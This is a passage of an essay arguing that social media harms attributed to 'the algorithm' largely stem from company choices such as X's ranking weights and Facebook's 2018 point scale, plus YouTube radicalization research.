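# Blaming "the algorithm" for harms that companies and users chose

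## What "the algorithm" refers to, and who sets each part of it

A recommender, or ranking system, determines which posts or videos a social media user sees and in what order. Amazon built the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and social media companies adopted the idea in the 2010s. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X now use recommenders to fill their main feeds. These companies make most of their money from advertising, so they want feeds that hold people's attention.

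When such a feed spreads something harmful, a news report or a regulator often says something like "the algorithm promoted hate". It's unclear whether "the algorithm" here means a piece of statistical software, everything around that software, or the company that owns it all. In *Automated Trouble*, Saurwein and Spencer-Smith (2021) collected press and academic reports from 2018 and 2019 about harms on Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter (now X). They concluded that commercial interests, platform design and user behavior contribute to such harms along with algorithms.

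### From upload to screen

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a clear, non-technical account in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). X published much of its recommender's code in March 2023 and a rebuilt version in January 2026. Together, these sources show fairly precisely who sets each part of the algorithm.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
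| Upload | People post text, pictures and videos | Uploaders |
| Candidates | The recommender gathers a shortlist for one user | Staff choose the sources, a trained model often picks from them, and viewers follow or block accounts |
| Prediction | A trained model estimates how likely the user is to like, reply, keep watching and so on | The model, from past behavior; staff choose which actions it predicts |
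| Scoring | Weights turn the predictions into one number per post | Staff and executives |
| Rules | Hand-written rules promote, demote or remove posts | Staff and executives |
| Display | The app presents the result | Designers; viewers then choose what to watch or tap |

Companies use a shortlist because scoring every post for every visitor would take too much computing power. In X's 2023 system, the shortlist held about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. In the 2026 version, a trained model searches posts from accounts the user doesn't follow for ones that match the user's history, according to the documentation X (2026) published with the code.

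The trained model, the part of a recommender that learns from data, is used mainly at the prediction step. Narayanan summarizes the method as looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. The model can learn from records of what people did that a certain person likes videos about restaurants in Princeton, without anyone at the company writing that down. But people choose which records the model learns from. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what users watched, rather than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data.

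The hand-written rules get less attention than the model, and companies sometimes talk as if they no longer existed. X says in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", and Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, called the system "purely AI" driven. Most of what X removed was hand-made input to the model. The same documentation lists ten filters that run before scoring, a rule that marks down repeated posts by one author, and another that adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. TikTok staff can override the ranking altogether. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite leaked company documents on "heating", in which employees push a chosen video into people's feeds until it reaches a set number of views.

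The display step also affects what the model learns. TikTok shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, so it can measure how long the user watched each one. The model then learns from those measurements. Narayanan points out that companies' psychologists work on the interface, and that very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking itself.

### The scoring formula

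The step from predictions to a ranking is simple arithmetic:

**score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …**

or, in words, the sum over all actions of weight times predicted probability. Every P is learned: it is the trained model's estimate that this user will take that action on this post. Every w is set: it is a number that staff choose, and it says how much the action counts. X's documentation lists fifteen actions, from likes, replies and reposts to opening a photo. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw the same line through the formula. Prediction, they write, is a forecasting task, and the weighting is "a judgment made by the platform".

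An invented example shows how the judgment about weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose the model gives one post a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, and gives another post 0.5%, 3% and 30%. X's 2023 code set the weights for these at 13.5, 1 and 0.5, so the first post scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33 and ranks above the second, which scores about 0.25. In August 2026 X published new weights, with replies down to 5. Changing only the reply weight in this example gives scores of 0.16 and about 0.2, so the second post now ranks first even though the model's predictions are the same.

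People at the companies choose these values, and nothing in the data determines them. Someone at X decided that copying a post's link should count forty times as much as liking it, a ratio reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the August release (Antipov, 2026). Facebook staff assigned points in much the same way when the company redesigned its feed in 2018.

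Real feeds are less sensitive to changes in weights than the two-post example, though. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 recommender as a simulation, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and changed one component at a time. Using the August 2026 weights barely altered the order of posts (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means no change). They also tried 2,083 different sets of weights to see whether any would reduce exposure to posts linking to low-credibility websites. About three quarters of them increased it.

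Changing the structure of the formula did help. Because the formula adds its terms together, a post with few expected replies can still score well if it has many expected one-click reactions, and low-credibility posts tend to draw that mix. Li and Gao added a rule that keeps a post's score low unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. In the simulation, this cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8%, with no loss of engagement. Adding the terms together is therefore a design choice with consequences, which is easy to miss when people argue only about the numbers in the formula.

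### Proxies and optimizers

Engagement means measured user activity, such as clicks, comments, shares and watch time. Companies rank by it as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they want but can't rank by directly. For example, a platform may want people to still be glad to use it in five years, but it has to pick the next video now, and it can record a click within seconds.

Proxies can go wrong in ordinary ways. YouTube used to rank videos by how likely people were to click on them, and uploaders responded with misleading and sexualized thumbnails. Around 2012 the company switched to watch time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two explanations for the switch in the literature: watch time was a better sign that viewers got what they came for, and it converted more directly into advertising. Both may be true, and in either case people at YouTube chose the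 old proxy, saw its effects and chose a new one.

An optimizer is whoever or whatever searches among options and keeps those that raise a measure. The trained model is the obvious candidate, but its role is a bit narrower than people tend to assume. In the design above, training rewards the model for accurate predictions, and an accurate prediction that nobody will click is as good as any other. The pursuit of clicks comes in when the recommender sorts posts by score and shows the top ones. (Some platforms also use methods that try out recommendations and learn from the response, which brings the learning and the pursuit closer together.)

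The company also optimizes, and would do so even without a trained model. It does this mainly through A/B tests, in which staff show two versions of the product to random groups of users, compare the groups on some measure, and keep the version that scores better. After a few thousand tests, a feed can be very good at raising engagement even though no one planned how it would do so. Employees have their own reasons to keep raising engagement because, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes, firms often tie performance reviews and incentives to engagement metrics.

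A/B tests don't show a company every effect of a change. Most tests are short. In a longer one, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Narayanan describes a deeper problem with harms to society as a whole. If a feed damages an election, the damage affects users in both groups of the test as well as people who don't use the platform, so comparing the two groups may not reveal it.

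People outside the company also optimize for the recommender. Saurwein and Spencer-Smith describe YouTube channels that made increasingly bizarre videos for small children, with familiar cartoon characters in disturbing situations, because such videos did well in recommendations. The people running these channels had a commercial motive. They tried different videos, checked their view counts and made more of whatever the recommender rewarded.

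### Three uses of one phrase

In the essay *Algorithm*, Tarleton Gillespie (2014) observes that engineers use the word to mean just a series of steps for getting from data to a result. In public debate, it means the whole arrangement of software, data, goals and people, and often the company itself. For recommenders, the three uses that matter are the trained model, the whole recommender, and the company.

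The meaning of "the algorithm promoted hate" depends on what "the algorithm" refers to. If it refers to the trained model, the claim is that something in the learned predictions favored hateful posts, which one could check by examining those predictions or replacing the model. If it refers to the whole recommender, the claim is that hateful posts reached more people than they would have under another arrangement, such as a chronological feed. Researchers can measure that without knowing which part was responsible. If it refers to the company, the claim is about what managers chose and what they knew at the time, and the evidence is memos, test results and testimony.

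People can mistake evidence about a whole recommender for evidence about its trained model. For example, an experiment may show that a ranked feed spreads more hostility than a chronological one. That supports a claim about the whole recommender, but it doesn't show that the trained model was the cause, because the ranked feed also contains weights and rules that people wrote.

Gillespie points out that a critic who says "Facebook's algorithm" may mean to hold Facebook to account, since the possessive ties the software to its owner, while a company can use the same word to distance itself from a bad result. The company's use is close to what some philosophers call agency laundering. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (Haugen is the former Facebook employee who leaked its internal documents) say it suits companies to portray their algorithms as "great beasts roaming the land" that they can steer but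 never tame. They call this portrayal fundamentally inaccurate.

Narayanan is less sure that engineers can tame their recommenders. He thinks they have very little control over what the systems end up doing, because a few adjustable numbers are a poor way to steer millions of people who react to the feed and to one another. The two positions are fairly compatible, since staff control the weights completely but may still be bad at foreseeing what a new weight will do. Blame then depends a lot on what they did once they saw its effects.

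### Machine proxy pursuit and the replacement question

Some writers on AI risk cite recommenders as evidence that machines pursue proxies on their own. Recommenders support that claim only if the trained system finds and follows a strategy no person chose for raising its proxy, which takes more than a company choosing a bad metric.

Some Black Netflix users complained that the service was showing them film thumbnails with Black actors who had only minor parts. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask users about race. Narayanan argues, plausibly, that these don't conflict, because a model can reconstruct something like race from viewing history as a side effect of finding patterns in it. If that's right, nobody at Netflix had to decide to target people this way.

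In most cases, responsibility is harder to assign. Advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus spread because a tiny fraction of people click on them, which is all an advertisement needs. The ad software favored them without anyone intending to disgust the public, but advertisers noticed and made more. Similarly, a manager who sets a high weight on comments probably hasn't chosen to promote insults. If insults draw comments, insulting posts will rise anyway, and it's unclear how much of that to attribute to the software.

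Asking whether a harm would remain if a simple rule serving the same metric replaced the trained model can help show how much the model contributes. For comments, the rule might sort posts by how many comments they got in the past day, in the same order for everyone. If insulting posts still came out on top, the metric and the habits of commenters would explain most of the harm, and the model's learning would explain little more. But if the harm came from matching particular dieting videos to particular teenagers who had never searched for them, the learned part would matter a good deal, because a count of comments couldn't do that matching.

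Some feeds have run without a trained model. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, combined a score for how close the user was to the poster, a weight for the type of item and the item's age, and engineers set all of it by hand. Some known abuses would also work without a trained model. Members of Reconquista Germanica, a German far-right group, posted the same hashtags on Twitter at the same time to get them into trending topics, a tactic that would work just as well against a rule that only counted hashtags.

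Li and Gao's simulation comes close to such a test. They replaced the predictor with several other designs, including one of the type that X adopted in 2026, and their altered formula kept its advantage with every one. When they trained the predictor on more data, the formula had a larger effect on how far posts spread. These results suggest that the formula matters whichever model is used, and matters more when the model is better. But all the replacements were trained models, so the simulation doesn't show what would have happened with a simple rule.

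The replacement question also has limits that simulation can't remove. The answer will often be a matter of degree, because a crude rule serves a metric less well and may cause much less of the same harm. A harm that survives the swap also needs a second comparison, with a chronological feed, because it might survive there too, and then the metric isn't the cause either. Outsiders can rarely run the swap on a live platform. When X released its code in 2026, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the training data and the final model were missing. Uploaders would also adapt to any new rule, so a test lasting a few weeks could miss most of its effect.

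Showing that the harm would vanish without the model doesn't settle who is to blame either. A company that installs a trained model, learns that it does harm and leaves it running has made a decision.

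## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: points that staff assigned

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its main feed, the News Feed, to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. MSI was a count of comments, reactions, reshares and other exchanges between users, with each kind worth a set number of points. The public knows an unusual amount about this decision because Frances Haugen leaked documents that reached US regulators, Congress and news organizations in 2021.

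### Falling engagement and a one-month deadline

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice. He cited research finding that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

Employees also discussed a less public motive, the fear that users might eventually leave. The Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz write in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem. The two motives are compatible because, as an employee said in a training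 video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

Staff then had to turn the goal into numbers quickly. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN) quotes a December 2017 note that asked how to set the weights scientifically "in a little over one month". Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 users in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the points were based partly on what users said they valued and partly on what led them to post more.

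Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noticed that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of the posts and comments themselves. In response, a Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was based on "significant" research and that the company had tested it three times on some users before launch. She added that it wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account.

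### The point scale

The December 2017 note gave these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as "love" or "angry"), or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, using 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

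Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a system "used to measure its success". *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, describes them as weights in the ranking itself. These uses differ because a measure of success affects posts only indirectly, through A/B tests. The note calls the scale the weight for "the metric", which fits the Journal's description, but the Post's documents also link the reaction values to individual posts' scores. Facebook probably used the points both ways. It's unclear whether the two sets of numbers always matched, but people at Facebook chose both.

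An invented example shows how much the ranking depended on the point values. It uses plain counts, whereas the live feed would use a trained model's predictions of those counts, and it leaves out the closeness multipliers.

| | Family photo | Political quarrel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 40 × 1 = 40 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Significant comments | 2 × 30 = 60 | 8 × 30 = 240 |
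| **Total on the 2018 scale** | **100** | **300** |
| **Total with anger at 0 and comments at 1** | **42** | **18** |

The quarrel scores three times as high as the competing post on the 2018 scale and lower on the other scale, though the predictions about what users will do are the same in both cases.

Comments supply 240 of the quarrel's 300 points. If Facebook had set only the angry reaction to zero, the quarrel would still have scored higher, 250 to 100. The angry emoji got most of the press attention, but it was rare. Merrill and Oremus report 429 million angry clicks a week in 2020, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry clicks come to about 2 billion points, compared with 63 billion for likes.

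The closeness multipliers could keep some quarrels from outranking the photo. A quarrel entirely among strangers would score 90, just below the photo if the photo's interactions counted in full, but one among members of the same group would score 150 and still rank above it.

### What publishers and parties did with it

At least one employee asked early on whether making reactions worth five likes would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. The employee raised the question "to play devil's advocate", in a comment that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced.

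By the summer of 2018, Facebook's surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that divisive posts were doing far better than anything else. He cited a BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

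BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had lost 13% of its visits in the first half of the year, so it had its own reasons to complain. But a Facebook researcher looked into the complaint in November 2018 and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher then examined 13 other popular publishers and sites and concluded that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed.

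Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents, but that "you use what works".

The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate about itself, and outside data only partly support it. The analyst Dominik Batorski examined Polish parties' public posts for a Washington Post report that Stars and Stripes (2021) also carried. Negative posts were more likely to be heavily shared after 2018. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official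 pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere.

Larger studies also find a change around 2018. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from public pages and groups that about 1,100 American users followed. They compared the political share of these posts with a forecast based on earlier years. The share was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year after the change and 22.1% above it by the fourth. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share rose because there were fewer posts about other things.

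Zaman and colleagues take this to mean that Facebook filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds. Their data can't show that, because they collected what pages and groups published, not what users saw. The result fits better with publishers adapting to the new ranking, or giving up. The four-year figure also covers the pandemic and the 2020 US election, which the forecast couldn't have accounted for.

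Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* analyzes data from Meta, Facebook's parent company, on news links from 2017 to 2019. Unreliable news articles got more engagement than reliable ones, and the gap was stable in the months before the update, then jumped when it took effect. Shaw attributes the jump to users seeing more reshares from people with similar views, which makes sharing partisan stories socially safer. That's plausible, but Facebook also raised the value of comments and reshares in the same update, and it's hard to separate the two effects.

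### The model that predicted resharing

Each of these weights multiplied a prediction from a trained model. Staff tested the feed without one of these predictions, which Facebook called "downstream MSI". It estimated how many comments and reshares a post would attract as it passed along a chain of reshares, from friends to friends of friends and beyond. A high estimate moved the post up. A user could therefore see a post partly because people further down the chain would probably share it or argue about it.

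Early tests showed that reducing this part of the ranking for posts about politics and health slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending it to other posts. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues in April 2020 after briefing Zuckerberg. She said he was open to testing, but wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

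One of the leaked notes, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a plan to remove the model's value from the ranking of all posts for 1% of users in countries at risk of violence. Two other groups would get simpler rules: one would slow posts that were moving quickly down a reshare chain, and the other would demote posts at least two reshares from the original. According to the note, all three measures had "proven effects" on misinformation. Staff wanted to cover every kind of post because the software that identified political posts missed many of them in these countries.

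These tests are good evidence that a trained model added to the harm. The model had learned to predict which posts were likely to be reshared, and staff didn't have to program in the fact that false and inflammatory posts often are. But staff decided that expected resharing should raise a post's rank. The tests compared the feed with and without the prediction, so they don't show how much more harm the model caused than a simple rule would have, such as promoting the posts people had reshared most that day. Such a rule would probably have caused some of the same harm, since simple limits on resharing also helped.

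An employee described a subtler effect of good predictions in a May 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", which Gizmodo published. If the feed hides posts from people a user doesn't care about, accepting a friend request has almost no downside. Users then collect weak connections, which give bad content more paths to spread. This effect should grow stronger as predictions improve, and there is no sign that anyone wanted it. Other employees disagreed in the comments, and the argument is harder to test than the one about resharing.

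### From five points for anger to none

Facebook gave the angry reaction five points, the same as "love" and "sad," and in 2018 it cut all the reactions to four. The important decision was to keep their values equal after data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That July staff began circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions, but the company dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. A second attempt failed later that year.

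Some employees hesitated for reasons other than engagement. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protests against corrupt governments can depend on posts that make people angry.

In 2020 Facebook cut all the reactions to 1.5 points and then, in September, cut "angry" to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5. According to a July document quoted by Metz, they consulted "Comms", presumably the communications department, about which number was "more externally defendable". Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Some of the improvement may have come from other values that Facebook adjusted at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

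The lack of any effect on activity is evidence against the idea that Facebook had to choose between a less angry feed and a busy one. Dropping downstream MSI everywhere might still have reduced activity, since that prediction may have mattered more to engagement.

Facebook could act faster when the ranking change reduced usage. In April 2018 it found that relying on MSI was reducing its daily Android users in India. By the end of September, according to Metz, it had identified 11 countries where it used a mix of MSI and more video. Facebook took until 2020 to address the angry reaction, more than a year after its researchers had connected the reaction to misinformation.

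However, one failure seems to have been unintended. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook usually demoted a suspect post by halving its score, which still left these posts far ahead of the rest. This was a mistake in how people had designed the scoring, not a strategy that a trained model had found.

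### The company's replies and the headlines

"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," Facebook said in 2021. In the longer statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that engaging with friends and family is better for people than the alternative. The spokesperson was right about the history, but Facebook's researchers had made a much smaller claim in the documents. They had written that the ranking rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were responding to it.

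Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to say that Facebook pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear next to it. This is a fair point against the idea that anyone set out to make users angry, but a weaker one against the charge that he put engagement ahead of a fix, which is what Stepanov's memo describes. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that "like any optimization", the system would get "exploited or taken advantage of". That blames the people who gamed the points and leaves out the staff who set them.

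The Journal and the Post both named the company in their headlines about the episode. The Journal's was "Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead." The Post blamed "Facebook's formula" and said in the line below the headline that Facebook engineers had given extra value to emoji reactions.

Outlets that summarized other people's work were more likely to blame the algorithm. Nieman Lab wrote in its 2021 headline that Facebook's algorithm prioritized anger, but said in the first sentence that engineers changed the algorithm to do so. In the headline of *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019), Nieman Lab said the change "spurred" an angry feed. The article reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip on which stories did well, but those data can't establish what caused the anger.

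The gap between headline and evidence is wider in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The study found that by early 2019, shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of Democratic parties. But Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said that "without the actual algorithm we cannot say what caused the change". Meta called the finding "implausible" because MSI had reduced the reach of public pages, such as those of parties.

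Accounts that name the company can also be inaccurate. Polskie Radio reported that Facebook "caused an online social-civil war in Poland". In the leaked report, Polish parties used "social civil war" to describe their own online politics.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 164* classifies the episode as harm by an AI system that Facebook "developed and deployed", but its description attributes the harm to the "heavy weighting" of reshared posts. Staff set that weighting, so a reader who counts such entries as evidence about AI would be counting a staff decision.

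### Facebook's ranking since 2025

The last point values in the leaked documents date from 2020, and it's unclear how much of MSI survives. Facebook showed people less news between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), but in January 2025 Meta said it would stop demoting political content.

Facebook has also gone back to promoting video, which the 2018 change was supposed to limit. An October 2025 update raised the number of same-day Reels (short videos) that users see by 50%, according to ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). In July 2025, Meta had said that Americans were spending over 20% more time watching video on Facebook than a year earlier, and it wanted viewing time to keep rising.

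In October 2026 Facebook introduced "Your Algorithm", which lets users type what they want to see more or less of. Meta says a language model interprets the request and the recommendations change within the same session (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Facebook may also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). These controls show what people want more directly than an angry emoji does. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click that emoji to show dislike, even though the click made Facebook show more posts of that kind. Users can't see or set the ranking weights through "Your Algorithm".

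## YouTube and the claim that recommendations radicalize viewers

Facebook staff set the points that favored angry posts. The best-known accusation against YouTube is that its recommender learned by itself to lead viewers from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones, a path critics call a "rabbit hole". If that happened, it would be a good example of machine proxy pursuit, because nobody at YouTube would have chosen the strategy.

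### The rabbit-hole claim

*YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, a New York Times essay by Zeynep Tufekci (2018), made the idea famous. During the 2016 US election campaign, she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article, and YouTube began to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on another account, it soon recommended conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

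Tufekci didn't think engineers had planned this. Google, which owns YouTube, earns more the longer people stay, and she wrote that the algorithm "seems to have concluded" that people are drawn to more extreme content than they started with. This is a guess about what the trained model had learned, and her test couldn't check it. She said good data were hard to come by, though a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions with help from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. In a Fortune report, *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, Morris (2018) called her exercise unscientific, but the headline presented her conclusion as fact.

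The best-known individual case is Caleb Cain, whom Kevin Roose profiled in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019). Cain was a liberal college dropout, broke and depressed, when YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux in late 2014. Molyneux, a Canadian talk show host, mixed advice about dating and job interviews with attacks on feminism. Cain moved on to other right-wing creators and, after the 2016 election, to open white nationalists. In 2018 YouTube began recommending left-wing creators who imitated the style of the right-wing ones, and their videos helped change his mind again.

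Cain gave Roose his YouTube history of more than 12,000 videos. This is unusually good evidence for a personal story, but the history only goes back to 2015, so Cain's memory is the only evidence for the recommendation that started his radicalization. The history also doesn't show which other videos YouTube offered him.

Roose blamed the recommender, but he also pointed to Cain's alienation, persuasive creators and decisions by YouTube's managers. In 2012, a month after the switch from clicks to watch time, YouTube let all creators earn money from advertisements. Far-right creators already made long videos, so they gained from both changes, though Roose wrote that YouTube didn't intend either change to help them. Current and former employees told him that executives rarely considered whether the recommender was spreading extreme content.

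Later versions of the story were simpler. The final episode of Roose's podcast *Rabbit Hole* described an internet "largely being run by these sophisticated artificial intelligences". PBS introduced Cain as someone who had "embraced white nationalism", although he told Roose that he never accepted the idea of a white ethnostate. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 263* consists of Roose's article and a set of labels, some assigned by software. The label for the main cause of the risk is "AI", although Roose also held creators and executives responsible.

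### Supply and demand

The political scientists Munger and Phillips (2022) offer another explanation in *Right-Wing YouTube*, arguing that YouTube made it easy to supply far-right videos to people who already had some interest in them. One person with a laptop can make an hour of political video in about an hour, and can earn money from advertisements, paid messages during live streams and monthly donations. Many isolated or underemployed young men had hours to fill, and people can listen to videos while they work, as Cain did when he got a job packing boxes in a warehouse.

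Munger and Phillips collected data on 35 right-wing channels. They distinguished mainstream conservatives from the alt-right, who openly advocate white nationalism, and from an "alt-lite" in between. Views of alt-right and alt-lite videos rose until mid-2017 and then fell steeply, even though those channels were uploading more. Views of conservative channels kept growing or leveled off. Munger and Phillips favor the explanation that many viewers had watched far-right videos for lack of anything closer to their own views, and left when mainstream conservatives arrived.

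A steep fall in far-right viewership counts against the theory that the recommender keeps pulling viewers toward extreme videos. But Munger and Phillips call their account a hypothesis, and they still give the recommender a large role. YouTube may also have made earlier changes that hurt far-right channels. The trends were harder to see when Munger and Phillips recounted views in May 2020, because old conservative videos had kept gaining views.

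In the blog post *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger applies the replacement question to one viewer, Cain, and asks how different the recommender would have had to be to prevent his radicalization. He imagines YouTube playing one program after another, as Fox News does, or Cain watching all of Molyneux's videos in order of popularity. He bets that the result would have been much the same.

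Munger's bet is more convincing about what kept Cain watching than about how he started. A self-help video brought a liberal to a political channel, and a trained model is good at finding that kind of match. Munger replies that Molyneux was so popular that almost any system would have shown him to Cain eventually, which is plausible but impossible to test. Munger also admits that Cain didn't start out xenophobic. At first, Cain seems to have wanted company and an irreverent style rather than far-right politics, but the people offering that company and style happened to be on the far right.

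The title of Munger's post refers to an exchange between Roose and Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive. When Roose suggested that people "tinker" with the algorithm, Wojcicki interrupted to say that "hopefully we do more than tinker" and that YouTube works "very scientifically". Munger argues that critics who call the recommender all-powerful are repeating the company's own advertising. He thinks critics of Facebook's targeted advertisements make the same mistake by assuming that the targeting works as well as Facebook tells its customers.

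YouTube still bears some responsibility because it chose to pay these creators and, for years, to enforce its hate speech rules loosely. *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, an essay excerpted by the Social Science Research Council, blames the platform as a whole.

### Automated accounts and real viewers

Many researchers have tested YouTube with audits, in which automated accounts watch videos by a fixed rule and record what the recommender suggests. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main ones. The largest used 100,000 automated accounts and found that YouTube directed right-wing accounts to ideologically extreme videos. Muhammad Haroon, who worked on it, told UC Davis that recommendations can "on their own, activate a cycle of exposure" to problematic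 videos. However, the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations.

In another audit, real people logged in to their own accounts and followed a fixed rule for clicking on suggestions. The suggestions modestly matched their politics and leaned somewhat right of center for everyone, including liberals. So audits find biased recommendations, but not the steep escalation toward extreme videos that Tufekci described. Their results may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of that platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time.

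Other researchers follow panels of users who agree to have their browsing recorded. These studies find that, on average, people don't watch more radical videos as the months pass or as a viewing session goes on. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, an account of one such study by CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the radical material people saw on YouTube correlated closely with what they looked for elsewhere, and that they often reached the videos through links on other websites. If the recommender drove radicalization, people should see more radical material on YouTube than they look for elsewhere.

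That pattern points toward users' own preferences, but the evidence would be weaker if YouTube used people's browsing on other sites to choose its recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes a test for this in which automated accounts watch one sports video, visit political or misleading news articles on other sites, and then return to YouTube to check whether its homepage has changed.

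An audit records what YouTube suggests to someone who clicks blindly, so it doesn't show what a real person would have watched otherwise. Panel data include what people watched but not what YouTube suggested to them.

### The counterfactual-bot study

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods. The researchers started with the desktop browsing histories of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. About 4,600 of them had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and the researchers cut these viewers' histories into stretches of 120 videos each.

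For the main experiment, the researchers chose 125 stretches, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right videos to varying degrees. Far-right stretches made up only about 1% of all stretches, so the researchers included far more of them than a random sample would have.

Each run of the experiment then went as follows:

1. Four automated accounts, or bots, watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
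2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stopped copying and chose only from recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel and compared the bots.

They defined the user's preference as a simple difference:

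**preference = partisanship of the copying bot's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos**

A positive number means that the real person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. A negative number would have supported the rabbit-hole claim. All three numbers were positive:

| How the bot chose its videos | Baseline difference |
| --- | --- |
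| Top of the sidebar | 0.029 |
| Random from the sidebar | 0.016 |
| Random from the homepage | 0.047 |

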